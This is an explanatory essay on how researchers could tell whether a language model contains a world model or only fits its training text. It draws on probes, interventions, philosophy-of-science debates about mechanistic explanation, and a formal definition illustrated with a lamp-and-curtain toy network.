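# What would justify saying that a language model has a world model rather than a good fit

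## What does it mean to say that a language model has a world model?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks of this kind. Saying that such a network has a world model means that some internal state of the network corresponds to the state of what the text describes, such as the position in a game or who is holding what in a story, and that the network uses that internal state to produce its output. The rival account is that the network is a very good fit to its data. Curve-fitting means choosing a function because it matches the observed data, without assuming anything about what produced them. A flexible enough function, fitted to enough text, might write sensible sentences about a chess game without any internal representation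 of the board.

### How the networks work, and how researchers look inside them

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the network's numerical values, called weights, so that it would give that token a slightly higher probability after the same text. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) points out in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that developers neither program a world model into the network nor explicitly train it to build one. Developers then train the network further, on worked examples and with rewards for good answers, but most of the debate about world models concerns what next-token prediction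 alone can produce.

A language model computes its output probabilities from the input text through a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists, moves information between positions in the text, and adds its own result. The network then converts the final list into a prediction. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, liken the running lists to a memory that every layer can read from and write to. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so a representation of the current position in this particular game would have to be in the activations.

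A probe is a simple function, usually linear (a weighted sum), that a researcher fits to predict a fact about the world from a network's activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations carry that information, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

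An intervention goes further by editing the activations while the network runs, to see whether the output changes as it should if the edited state were real. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, the network first completes "The capital of France is" and the researcher stores its activations. The researcher then runs the network on "The capital of Germany is" and, partway through, swaps in one component of the stored activations. If the network now answers "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depended on.

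The remaining tool, the out-of-distribution test, doesn't examine the inside of the network. It uses a kind of input that was absent or very rare in the training data. Mitchell describes one such test on a network that played the video game Breakout well. In the game, the player slides a paddle to hit a ball at bricks. When the researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down the screen, a change that a human player would hardly notice, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned pixel patterns specific to the original game rather than a general concept of a paddle or a ball.

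### What the dispute is about

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* weighs the argument against the record of older and smaller networks, which often did well by relying on cues that merely correlated with the right answer. One network, trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, tended to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its training data were more often photographed with one. In 2019, another network scored highly at judging whether one sentence implies another, but its score fell when testers gave it sentences in which shared wording was no longer a useful clue.

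Sceptics suspect language models of the same thing on a much larger scale. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes their success to "approximate retrieval" from a huge store of memorised text. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that training on text would not bring a machine close to human intelligence even if it continued "until the heat death of the universe". LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he holds much the same view, that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. The sceptical position is widely known by the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which argues against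 the strong form of this position, describes it as the idea that statistics about which tokens occur together, and surface patterns such as those of syntax, can ultimately explain everything a language model does.

By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network that learns to predict text accurately also learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah as holding a similar view.

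The reasoning behind this view is that what people write depends partly on the situation they are describing, so a network that keeps track of the situation should predict better than one that does not, and training rewards better prediction. Jacob Andreas's talk *Language Models as World Models* uses a story from the thesis of the AI researcher Eugene Charniak. Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. "He will", she goes on, and the text stops there. To continue it well, a predictor has to get right which top Jack owns, which one Janet has yet to buy, and what people do with a present they already have.

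That is a reason to expect training to produce world models, but it doesn't show that training does, since there may be easier ways to predict well. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, illustrates this with chess. Famous openings appear in print so often that a model can predict the next move from statistics alone. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so memory is of little help, and at that stage ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model began to play illegal moves. Marcus concludes that they had no internal model of the board. His examples date from 2025 and are a poor guide to newer systems, but his method of looking at cases that memorised text cannot cover is sound enough.

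Some of the sceptics' targets are also out of date. "Surface statistics" exactly describes *n*-gram models, the statistical language models of earlier decades, which predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate among language scientists, calls it a strawman to treat modern networks as more of the same, because neural networks can in principle implement rich generative systems very different from counts of strings. But showing that a network could implement such a system doesn't show that a particular network has learned one.

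Mitchell's position is between the two camps, but closer to the sceptics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* she finds some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains, chiefly a small one that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in large language models. She thinks that even in the narrow cases, much of the success may come from "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules of thumb that each cover a small range of situations. Her essays and the one poll she cites, from 2022, predate the models of 2026. In that poll, researchers on language processing split almost evenly over whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. Because the question was about understanding, and what might be possible with enough data and computing power, the poll is at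 best a rough guide to opinion on world models.

### Why perfect output does not settle it

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an example of why correct predictions alone don't show that a program has a world model. A program could report the state of a tic-tac-toe board after any sequence of moves by using a lookup table that lists every possible sequence with the resulting board. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so the table would fit on any ordinary computer. The program would never make a mistake, yet, as Li and colleagues write, it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

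A program could instead keep a grid of nine squares in memory and mark one square at each move. It would give the same answers as the table on every legal game, so no test on legal games could tell them apart. But two orders of play that lead to the same position put the grid program in the same internal state, while the table stores them as separate, unconnected rows. Changing a square in the grid changes every later answer in that game to match, while changing one row of the table leaves the other rows as they were. The table has no rows for a board of sixteen squares, whereas the grid program needs only a larger grid.

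No language model is a complete lookup table, because there are far too many possible texts to list, but such a table is a useful limiting case because it shows that different processes can produce the same correct outputs, however many we record. Millière and Buckner describe a more realistic example. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can follow another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still called for the same inference, and performance fell sharply. The test is a reasonable measure of children because psychologists have grounds for assuming how children solve it. They lack those grounds for a network that may have met the standard stories in its training data. Millière and Buckner add that errors are also hard to interpret.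 People make mistakes at things they are able to do when they are tired or their memory is overloaded, and a network's mistake need not prove that it lacks the ability.

### Three uses of the term

The disagreement arises partly because people use "world model" to mean different things. The Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today".

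In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, a world model is a simulator that predicts the effects of actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) expresses what the simulator must capture as p(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, e), the probability of each possible next state given the present state s<sub>t</sub>, the action a<sub>t</sub> and the environment e, such as a particular kitchen. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside an imitation of a video game generated by its own learned simulator, aiming to move the agent back to the real game afterwards. LeCun likewise describes a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Engineers know that such a system contains a simulator because they build it as a separate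 part.

An older use comes from psychology. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out various actions and pick the best before acting. Mitchell's standard for human understanding descends from this idea. She asks for models that are compressed, capture causes, and let a person run them forward to answer questions such as what would have happened if the driver had not braked in time.

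Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, usually use the term more modestly, to mean an internal representation of the current state of whatever the data describe. The state is how things stand at a moment, such as a board position, and the dynamics are the rules by which it changes. Li and colleagues deliberately require only the state, so a network can meet their standard without being able to simulate what an action would do.

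Andreas proposed a scale, retold in Mitchell's first essay, that shows how much these uses differ. It ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. A lookup table answers only the questions somebody has stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulation of gravity. This is a what-if question, meaning one about how a system would behave if some condition were different. Mitchell placed language models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story at about the level of the orrery, and knew of little evidence that they have anything like the simulation.

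The rest of this report uses "world model" in the interpretability sense, to mean an internal state that corresponds to the state of what the data describe and that the network uses to produce its output. Separating the senses resolves some of the disagreement. LeCun could be right that language models cannot simulate the results of actions well enough to act intelligently, even if a particular network keeps track of a game board. Evidence from board games supports only a small part of Sutskever's claim, because that claim covers far more than board games.

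### Why the answer matters

The skin-lesion network would have done worse in a clinic once the staff stopped laying rulers beside suspicious moles, despite its high test scores. Li and colleagues observe that the crucial question is often whether high performance has any chance of lasting outside the test conditions. It has a chance if the network works out its answers from the state of things, because the link between the state and the right answer can hold when the surface cues change. The network may still fail if the input is strange enough to make it misjudge the state.

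The answer also determines how much we can learn from a network's activations. Li and colleagues imagine a network that uses a camera to steer a robot vacuum cleaner, and whose activations contain a simplified floor plan showing the robot's position. If the motor commands depend on that plan, an engineer who reads it can tell where the robot will go next, and can redirect it by editing the plan. But the plan might be a by-product, with the commands coming from another part of the network that reacts directly to patterns in the camera image. The engineer could then read the plan accurately but not use it to predict where the robot will go.

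## How do philosophers of science tell a fitted curve from a model of a mechanism?

Philosophers of science have long asked whether a model that predicts something well also explains it. A fitted curve need only match the data. A phenomenological law correctly describes how observable quantities vary together, but not what produces the pattern. A mechanistic model has parts and relations that correspond to the parts and causal relations that produce the phenomenon. The tic-tac-toe program with a grid has parts that correspond to the squares, while the lookup table has none.

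In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver gives several examples of prediction without explanation. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions by supposing that each one moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle. But nobody now believes that epicycles explain why planets move in the way that Newton's gravity does. Craver's other examples are Balmer's formula for the light hydrogen gives off, Snell's law for the bending of light, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse.

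### Fitting the lines of hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain wavelengths only, which show up as separate coloured lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that matched four of these lines:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is a whole number no smaller than 3. For n = 3 the fraction is 9/5, so the wavelength is about 6562 ångströms, which is in the red part of the spectrum.

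A cubic polynomial, a curve with four adjustable numbers, can match the same four lines exactly. The table compares the two, with the cubic fitted to the wavelengths for n = 3 to 6.

| n | Balmer's formula | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562 | 6562 |
| 4 | 4861 | 4861 |
| 5 | 4340 | 4340 |
| 6 | 4101 | 4101 |
| 7 | 3970 | 3246 |
| 8 | 3889 | 877 |
| 9 | 3835 | −3906 |

The cubic misses the next line by more than 700 ångströms, and by n = 9 it gives an impossible negative wavelength. Its perfect match to the first four lines was no evidence for it, because a cubic can be fitted to any four wavelengths. Balmer's formula has only one adjustable constant, although he also chose its form to suit the data. He used it to calculate a fifth line, then learned from a colleague that astronomers had already measured that line and several others, close to the wavelengths the formula predicts.

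Real measurements also contain errors, and a flexible curve can bend to follow the errors as well as the regularity behind them. It then matches the old data better and predicts new data worse. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that the risk of overfitting gives scientists a reason to prefer simpler curves. They used a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

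AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given kind assigns to the observed data. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Under certain assumptions, the score estimates how well the curve will predict new data from the same source. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that scientists who appeal to it are relying on background facts about the case. Akaike's criterion also can't distinguish a law from a mechanism. Balmer's formula might score better than a more complicated curve, but the source of the data is hydrogen, so the score doesn't estimate how well the formula would predict the behaviour of a different atom.

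Overfitting may also be the reason that scientists give more credit for predicting an observation than for accommodating it, which means building a theory to match an observation they already have. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, gives the example of a scientist who already has her results and pretends to have predicted them. Most people would call that cheating, which makes little sense unless prediction supports a theory better than accommodation does. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. A scientist cannot have adjusted her theory to fit an observation that she didn't use, so if the theory gets that observation right, she probably didn't overfit. This holds even if the observation was made before the theory, so Balmer's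 fifth line counts as a prediction although astronomers had measured it before he calculated it. However, Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own.

Neural networks complicate the case for simplicity, because some of them match noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is surprising only if we expect simpler models to generalise better. A language model's large number of weights is therefore poor evidence that it has merely fitted its training text. But success on new text of the same kind is not evidence that it models a mechanism either, since Balmer's formula predicted new spectral lines of hydrogen without describing anything inside the atom.

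### What-if questions

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed a mechanism for the lines. In his model, an electron circles the nucleus of the atom but can occupy only certain orbits, each with a fixed energy. When the electron drops from an outer orbit to an inner one, the atom gives off the difference in energy as light, and a bigger difference means a shorter wavelength. For drops to the second orbit, the model gives

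1/λ = R Z² (1/2² − 1/n²)

Here n is the number of the outer orbit, Z is the electric charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen), and R is a constant that Bohr calculated from the mass and charge of the electron and other known quantities. With Z = 1, this equation rearranges into Balmer's formula, and 4/R equals Balmer's constant, 3645.6.

Suppose the charge of the nucleus doubles. Balmer's formula has no term for the charge, so it can't be used to predict the effect. Craver goes further and argues that the formula has no variable anyone could manipulate, since n only numbers the lines. In Bohr's equation, doubling the charge raises Z² from 1 to 4, so the wavelength for the transition from the third orbit to the second falls from 6562 ångströms to a quarter of that, or about 1640. Helium that has lost one of its two electrons has twice hydrogen's nuclear charge and a single electron, and it does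 give off light at about 1640 ångströms.

Bohr's model was still wrong about some things, and physicists no longer think electrons travel in circular orbits. It gave the right answer because atoms do have fixed energy levels, which depend on the charge of the nucleus as he described. So a correct answer to a question like this is evidence that a model has captured part of what produces the phenomenon, but it doesn't show that every part of the model is real.

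The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of explanation on what-if questions in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In his view, an explanation answers such questions because the relationship it describes still holds when somebody actually changes the condition. Woodward calls such a change an intervention, which alters only one factor and that factor's effects. Editing a network's activations is meant to be an intervention. The barometer's reading doesn't explain a storm, because forcing the needle down does not bring one on. Craver points out that it isn't enough for a what-if statement to be true. If a rooster were crowing, dawn would probably be near, but nobody can bring on the dawn by making a rooster crow.

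Snell's law passes this test, although Craver classes it as a phenomenological law. It relates the angles at which a beam of light enters and leaves the boundary between two materials:

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

The angles θ₁ and θ₂ are measured from a line perpendicular to the boundary, and n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. If a laser beam in water (1.33) meets glass (1.5) at 30 degrees, it continues at about 26 degrees. If we replace the glass with diamond (2.42), the angle is about 16 degrees. So we can use the law to predict the results of interventions. But the law doesn't describe what happens to light in water or glass, so it doesn't explain why the beam bends.

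Models therefore differ in how many what-if questions they let us answer. Balmer's formula lets us answer almost none, Snell's law some, and a model of the mechanism typically more, because it also covers conditions under which the law would change or fail. The number of answers alone doesn't establish that a model describes a mechanism, since a large collection of local laws could also let us answer many questions.

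Craver illustrates the practical difference with psychologist Daniel Povinelli's experiment on chimpanzees that had learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli gave them a tube with a trap in the floor that caught the peanut if they pushed it from the wrong end. Only three of the seven learned to avoid the trap. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was harmlessly at the top, they still inserted the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. Craver takes this as a sign that they had learned a rule about the stick rather than how the trap worked. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the old rule still got them the peanut, so they had no reason to abandon it. To tell a rule from an understanding of the mechanism, an experimenter needs a case in which the two lead to different results.

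### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Craver's main example is the nerve impulse. A nerve cell at rest has a voltage across its outer membrane of about −60 to −70 millivolts. When the cell fires, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, because sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) flow in and potassium ions flow out. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane, based on experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

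I = C dV/dt + G<sub>K</sub> n⁴ (V − V<sub>K</sub>) + G<sub>Na</sub> m³h (V − V<sub>Na</sub>) + G<sub>l</sub> (V − V<sub>l</sub>)

The four terms stand for the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for that kind of ion, a measure of how easily the ion can cross, and each bracket gives the electrical force driving it. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes and determine how much of the possible current flows at each moment. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to reproduce the shape of the impulse, its threshold and many other features, and they won a Nobel Prize for it.

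Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the maximum potassium and sodium conductances directly, but they chose the expressions for n, m and h because these fitted the data and were easy to calculate with. They also suggested a physical picture, in which potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are is n⁴. When n is one half, about 6 per cent of the crossing points would be open. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, since equations of a very different form would probably have worked equally well.

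In Craver's terms, a how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon if they existed and were organised in the right way. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit what scientists already know about the parts. Evidence about the parts moves a model along this scale. For years, the idea that ions pass through channels in the membrane was only a conjecture. The neuroscientist Bertil Hille recalled that at scientific meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent researchers would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about the mechanism. Scientists later recorded the current through individual channels, isolated the proteins that form them, and blocked them with drugs. These methods rely on different assumptions, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

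Some of the useful evidence was unrelated to the voltage that the equation was built to reproduce. When sodium channels open, a very small amount of charge moves within the membrane. This movement seems to play no part in the cell's signalling, but the actual mechanism has to produce it, so it helps scientists choose between possible mechanisms that give the same impulse. Abnormal conditions also help, because two models can make the same predictions for healthy nerve cells but different ones for cells whose sodium channels are blocked by a poison.

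Models also differ in how much of the mechanism they describe. Craver places them on a scale from a sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description, which includes every relevant part. Even a very detailed model can be pure conjecture. Scientists can hide a gap from themselves by giving it a name, and Craver's examples of such filler terms include "process", "encode" and "represent". In research on language models, for instance, it's easy to write that a network "represents the board" without knowing which activations do so or how later computations depend on them.

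Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, stated the demand for real parts as a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Kaplan later clarified that a model needs only one variable that corresponds to a part of the mechanism and one dependency that corresponds to a causal relation within it.

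### Abstraction on purpose

Critics object that this approach undervalues models that leave out the details of a mechanism for good reason. Arnon Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* argues that the 1952 model is an abstraction rather than the incomplete sketch that Craver takes it to be. It omits details because they don't matter to the question, whereas a sketch omits details that its author would include if they were known. Levy asks how events in a great many channels add up to the impulse of a whole cell. To answer that, we need to know only that each channel is either open or closed, that it opens independently of the others, and that its chance of being open depends on the voltage. With many such channels, the random openings average out into the smooth current that the equation describes, whatever the shape of the protein.

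Levy shows that Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this minimal picture. They looked for the electrical trace that molecules would leave if they carried ions across the membrane, and didn't find it. They also found that temperature affected how fast the membrane's conductance changed but not its maximum, as one would expect if warmth makes channels open faster without adding to their number. By 1980, recordings from single sodium channels showed them switching on and off at random, and the sum of several hundred recordings resembled the current of a whole cell. This confirmed the picture before biologists knew the channels' detailed structure. Levy also notes that Craver quotes Hodgkin and Huxley's warning but leaves out what they wrote straight after it, that changes in how easily ions cross the membrane were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had fitted.

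Levy is persuasive about what the model explains. He agrees with Craver that it doesn't explain how a channel opens, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about which question the model was meant to answer. Carrillo and Knuuttila (2023) are more sceptical in *Mechanisms and the problem of abstract models*. They think Hodgkin and Huxley showed that ionic currents could in principle account for the change in voltage, but did not explain how the current relates to the movements of individual ions.

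### Explaining what different mechanisms have in common

*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross 2015) presents a harder case for Kaplan and Craver. Some nerve cells, called class I, fire slowly in response to a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current rises. They occur in crustaceans, in rats and throughout the mammalian cortex, and their machinery varies enormously. There are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single cell typically uses over a dozen types of channel. Neuroscientists wanted to know why such different cells behave alike.

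In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the central part of the answer. They studied models that switch from rest to repeated firing in one particular way, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle. All the models of class I cells do this. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that every such model reduces to the same equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ gives the cell's position in its firing cycle, θ′ is the rate at which that position changes, and r depends on the incoming current. If r is negative, θ settles at a resting value. If r is positive, the right-hand side is always above zero, so θ keeps going round and the cell fires once per turn, every π/√r units of time. The firing rate therefore rises smoothly from zero as r increases, doubling each time r quadruples, the behaviour that defines the class.

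Neither quantity in the equation corresponds to a part of the cell. Ross concludes that the model fails the mapping requirement but still explains, because the reduction shows that the differences between the cells do not affect this behaviour. She concedes that the equation alone might only describe the firing. The explanation consists of the equation together with the proof that many different models reduce to it.

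A defender of mechanisms can reply that the theorem applies to a cell only if the cell starts firing in the right way, which depends on its channels. Ross already accepts that explaining why one cell belongs to class I requires a mechanism. She asks what all class I cells have in common, and a list of one cell's channels would not answer that. Her example therefore counts against the claim that every explanation in neuroscience has to map a mechanism's parts. It doesn't support treating a good fit as an explanation, because Ermentrout and Kopell didn't arrive at their equation by fitting firing rates.

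Ross also criticises Kaplan and Craver for holding that an explanation improves as scientists add relevant detail. Kaplan wrote this in 2011, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies being committed to the view that more detail is always better. He points out that a complete description would often be too unwieldy to use.

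Carrillo and Knuuttila also discuss a rival model of the nerve impulse, by Thomas Heimburg and Andrew Jackson, which treats the impulse as a phase transition, a change of state like melting. This model doesn't break the cell down into channels and ions, but it does more than restate the data. They argue that defenders of mechanisms must therefore either stretch the word "mechanism" until it covers almost any model, or accept that many abstract models are not mechanistic and perhaps don't explain anything. Broadening the word moderately may be defensible. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some neural network models of the brain count as mechanistic if the mapping between network and brain is suitably abstract.

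### One law, two questions

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reply to a related complaint by Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla. Woodward and Rescorla argue that if only mechanisms explain, then a phenomenological law such as the ideal gas law explains nothing, even though scientists routinely use it in explanations. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n, with R a constant.

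Siegel and Craver ask what the law is supposed to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Warming the air from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius (293 to 353 degrees above absolute zero) increases its volume by about a fifth if the pressure stays the same. The heat caused the balloon to expand and burst, and the gas law is part of a good explanation of why. Now suppose someone asks why gases expand when heated. The gas law can't answer this question, because it only restates in mathematical form that they do. The answer has to describe the molecules, which move faster in a hot gas and push harder on the walls.

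Siegel and Craver conclude that the critics confuse phenomenological laws with phenomenal models. A phenomenal model describes only a mechanism's inputs and outputs, so it can't explain how the mechanism works. A phenomenological law can still explain an event by identifying its cause. The same equation may therefore explain why an event happened but only describe what the mechanism does.

This is a good reply to the complaint about the gas law, but it doesn't answer Ross's example, since she asks neither what caused a particular event nor how a particular cell works. It does bring Craver's view closer to Levy's, because Siegel and Craver accept that a model can leave out a mechanism's individual parts and still be a genuine, if incomplete, explanation, as long as it captures how the mechanism is organised.

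### Is the line sharp?

A model is phenomenal only if it contains no information at all about the mechanism, but scientists cannot always tell from the equation whether it does. Hodgkin and Huxley raised n to the fourth power because it fitted the data, and biologists later discovered that the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape when it opens. The discovery left the equation unchanged but gave scientists evidence that something in the cell corresponds to it.

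Beyond that line, models differ by degree in how many of the parts they describe, how strong the evidence for that description is, and how wide a range of what-if questions they can be used to answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, as Bohr's model did when it gave the right wavelengths with the wrong orbits.

The distinction applies to language models in two places. One is the relation between the network and whatever its text describes. A network that predicts moves in a board game might have activations that correspond to the squares, or it might only relate past moves to likely next ones, as a phenomenal model would. Applying the mapping requirement here is an analogy, because Kaplan and Craver wrote about models whose variables scientists had chosen and could interpret. Nobody assigns meanings to a network's activations, so researchers have to discover whether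 they correspond to anything.

The distinction also applies to the researchers' account of the network. The statement that the network "keeps track of the board" is a claim about the mechanism that produces its output. If the only evidence for that claim is that the output is correct, the account is a how-possibly model, and the network may work in some other way.

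## What must be true inside a network for it to contain a world model?

A network can model the world even if nobody has a mechanistic account of the network. For example, a robot's network might use an internal floor plan to steer while its engineers have only a formula that happens to predict its route. We can also know exactly how a system works when it has no model of its subject, as with the tic-tac-toe lookup table.

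A probe is a fitted function, so it can overfit. Even if it predicts well on new inputs, it only describes how activations relate to a fact about the world, without explaining what produces that relation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out what would make an account of a network more than a fit. The researcher writes down a simple causal model H of the steps the network supposedly goes through, and a translation τ from the network's activations to the variables of H. The account is correct if

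τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here L is the network, i is an edit to its activations, and ω(i) is the matching change to the model H. For every edit the translation covers, running the edited network and translating the result must give the same values as running the changed H. If the two agree only without edits, H is just a how-possibly model, meaning it describes one way the network could work. Geiger and colleagues add that the choice of translation needs limits, because a loose enough translation would let too many accounts pass.

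H need not describe anything outside the network, so a correct account of a lookup table would also pass. A definition of a world model must therefore also refer to the world being modeled.

### The definition

Li and colleagues start with a network f that turns an input X into an output Y. The input comes from a world W through an observation function α, such as a camera or a person writing down what happens. They then cut the network at some layer. The computation from the input to the activations Z at that layer is f₁, and the computation from there to the output is f₂. The network contains a world model M if there is a function φ₁ from the world to M, and a function g from the activations to M, such that

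φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The circles mean that the functions apply one after another, starting from the right. The equation describes two routes from the world to M. In the first, φ₁ maps the world directly to a simplified version of it. In the second, an observation of the world goes into the network, and g reads the activations at the chosen layer. Both routes must give the same result, or nearly the same, since real networks are rarely exact.

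Both φ₁ and g must also be simple. If g could be arbitrarily complex, it could work out a chess position from just a copy of the moves, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. If φ₁ could be anything, we could add up randomly chosen activations and call the total a feature of the world. In practice, g is usually a linear probe, and φ₁ is something a person can describe and judge. Li and colleagues admit that "describable by a person" is a vague standard.

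Their main example is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. The network, an older type than today's language models, updated a single list of 4,096 activations as it read. The training data did not label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, yet one activation closely tracked the difference. Radford and colleagues correctly classified 92.30 per cent of a standard collection of film reviews by comparing this activation with a threshold, and 92.88 per cent with a classifier that used all 4,096 activations.

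The table sets this example beside an invented one, a small network that reads about a lamp and a curtain.

| Symbol | Review network | Lamp network |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | Reviewers and their opinions | A room with a lamp and a curtain |
| α, the observation | Writing and collecting reviews | Writing down what happens in the room |
| X, the input | The review so far | The written record |
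| Z, the activations | 4,096 numbers | Three numbers |
| Y, the output | The next character | "Bright" or "dark" |
| M, the world model | The reviewer's sentiment | Whether the lamp is on and the curtain open |
| φ₁, from world to M | A person's judgement | Looking at the room |
| g, from activations to M | Picking out one activation | Weighted sums |

### A lamp and a curtain

The lamp is off at first. At two moments a writer notes whether somebody pressed the switch, and then whether the curtain is open. The next word is "bright" if the lamp is on or the curtain is open, and otherwise "dark". After "Pressed. Pressed. Curtain closed. The room is", the next word is "dark", because the second press turned the lamp off again.

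Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for "pressed" and 0 for "not pressed", and let c be 1 if the curtain is open. A network could compute three activations:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

z₃ = c

With no presses, z₁ and z₂ are both 0. With one press they are 1 and 0, and with two they are 2 and 1. The weighted sum z₁ − 2z₂ is 0, 1 and 0 in the three cases, so it is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The network outputs "bright" if z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ is at least 1. Reading the lamp from z₁ − 2z₂ and the curtain from z₃ gives the same result as looking at the room, so the network satisfies the basic definition.

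### What the further conditions exclude

Many networks that do nothing interesting would also qualify, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. Otherwise the network may just be passing on what the data already contained.

The lamp passes because no linear probe can read its state from the input. Whatever weights the probe gives to the two entries, its scores for no presses and for two presses have the same sum as its scores for the first press alone and for the second alone. A threshold that separated "on" from "off" would need both "on" scores above it and both "off" scores below it, which would make the two sums unequal. A linear probe can read the curtain from the input, so the pair counts as learned only because of the lamp.

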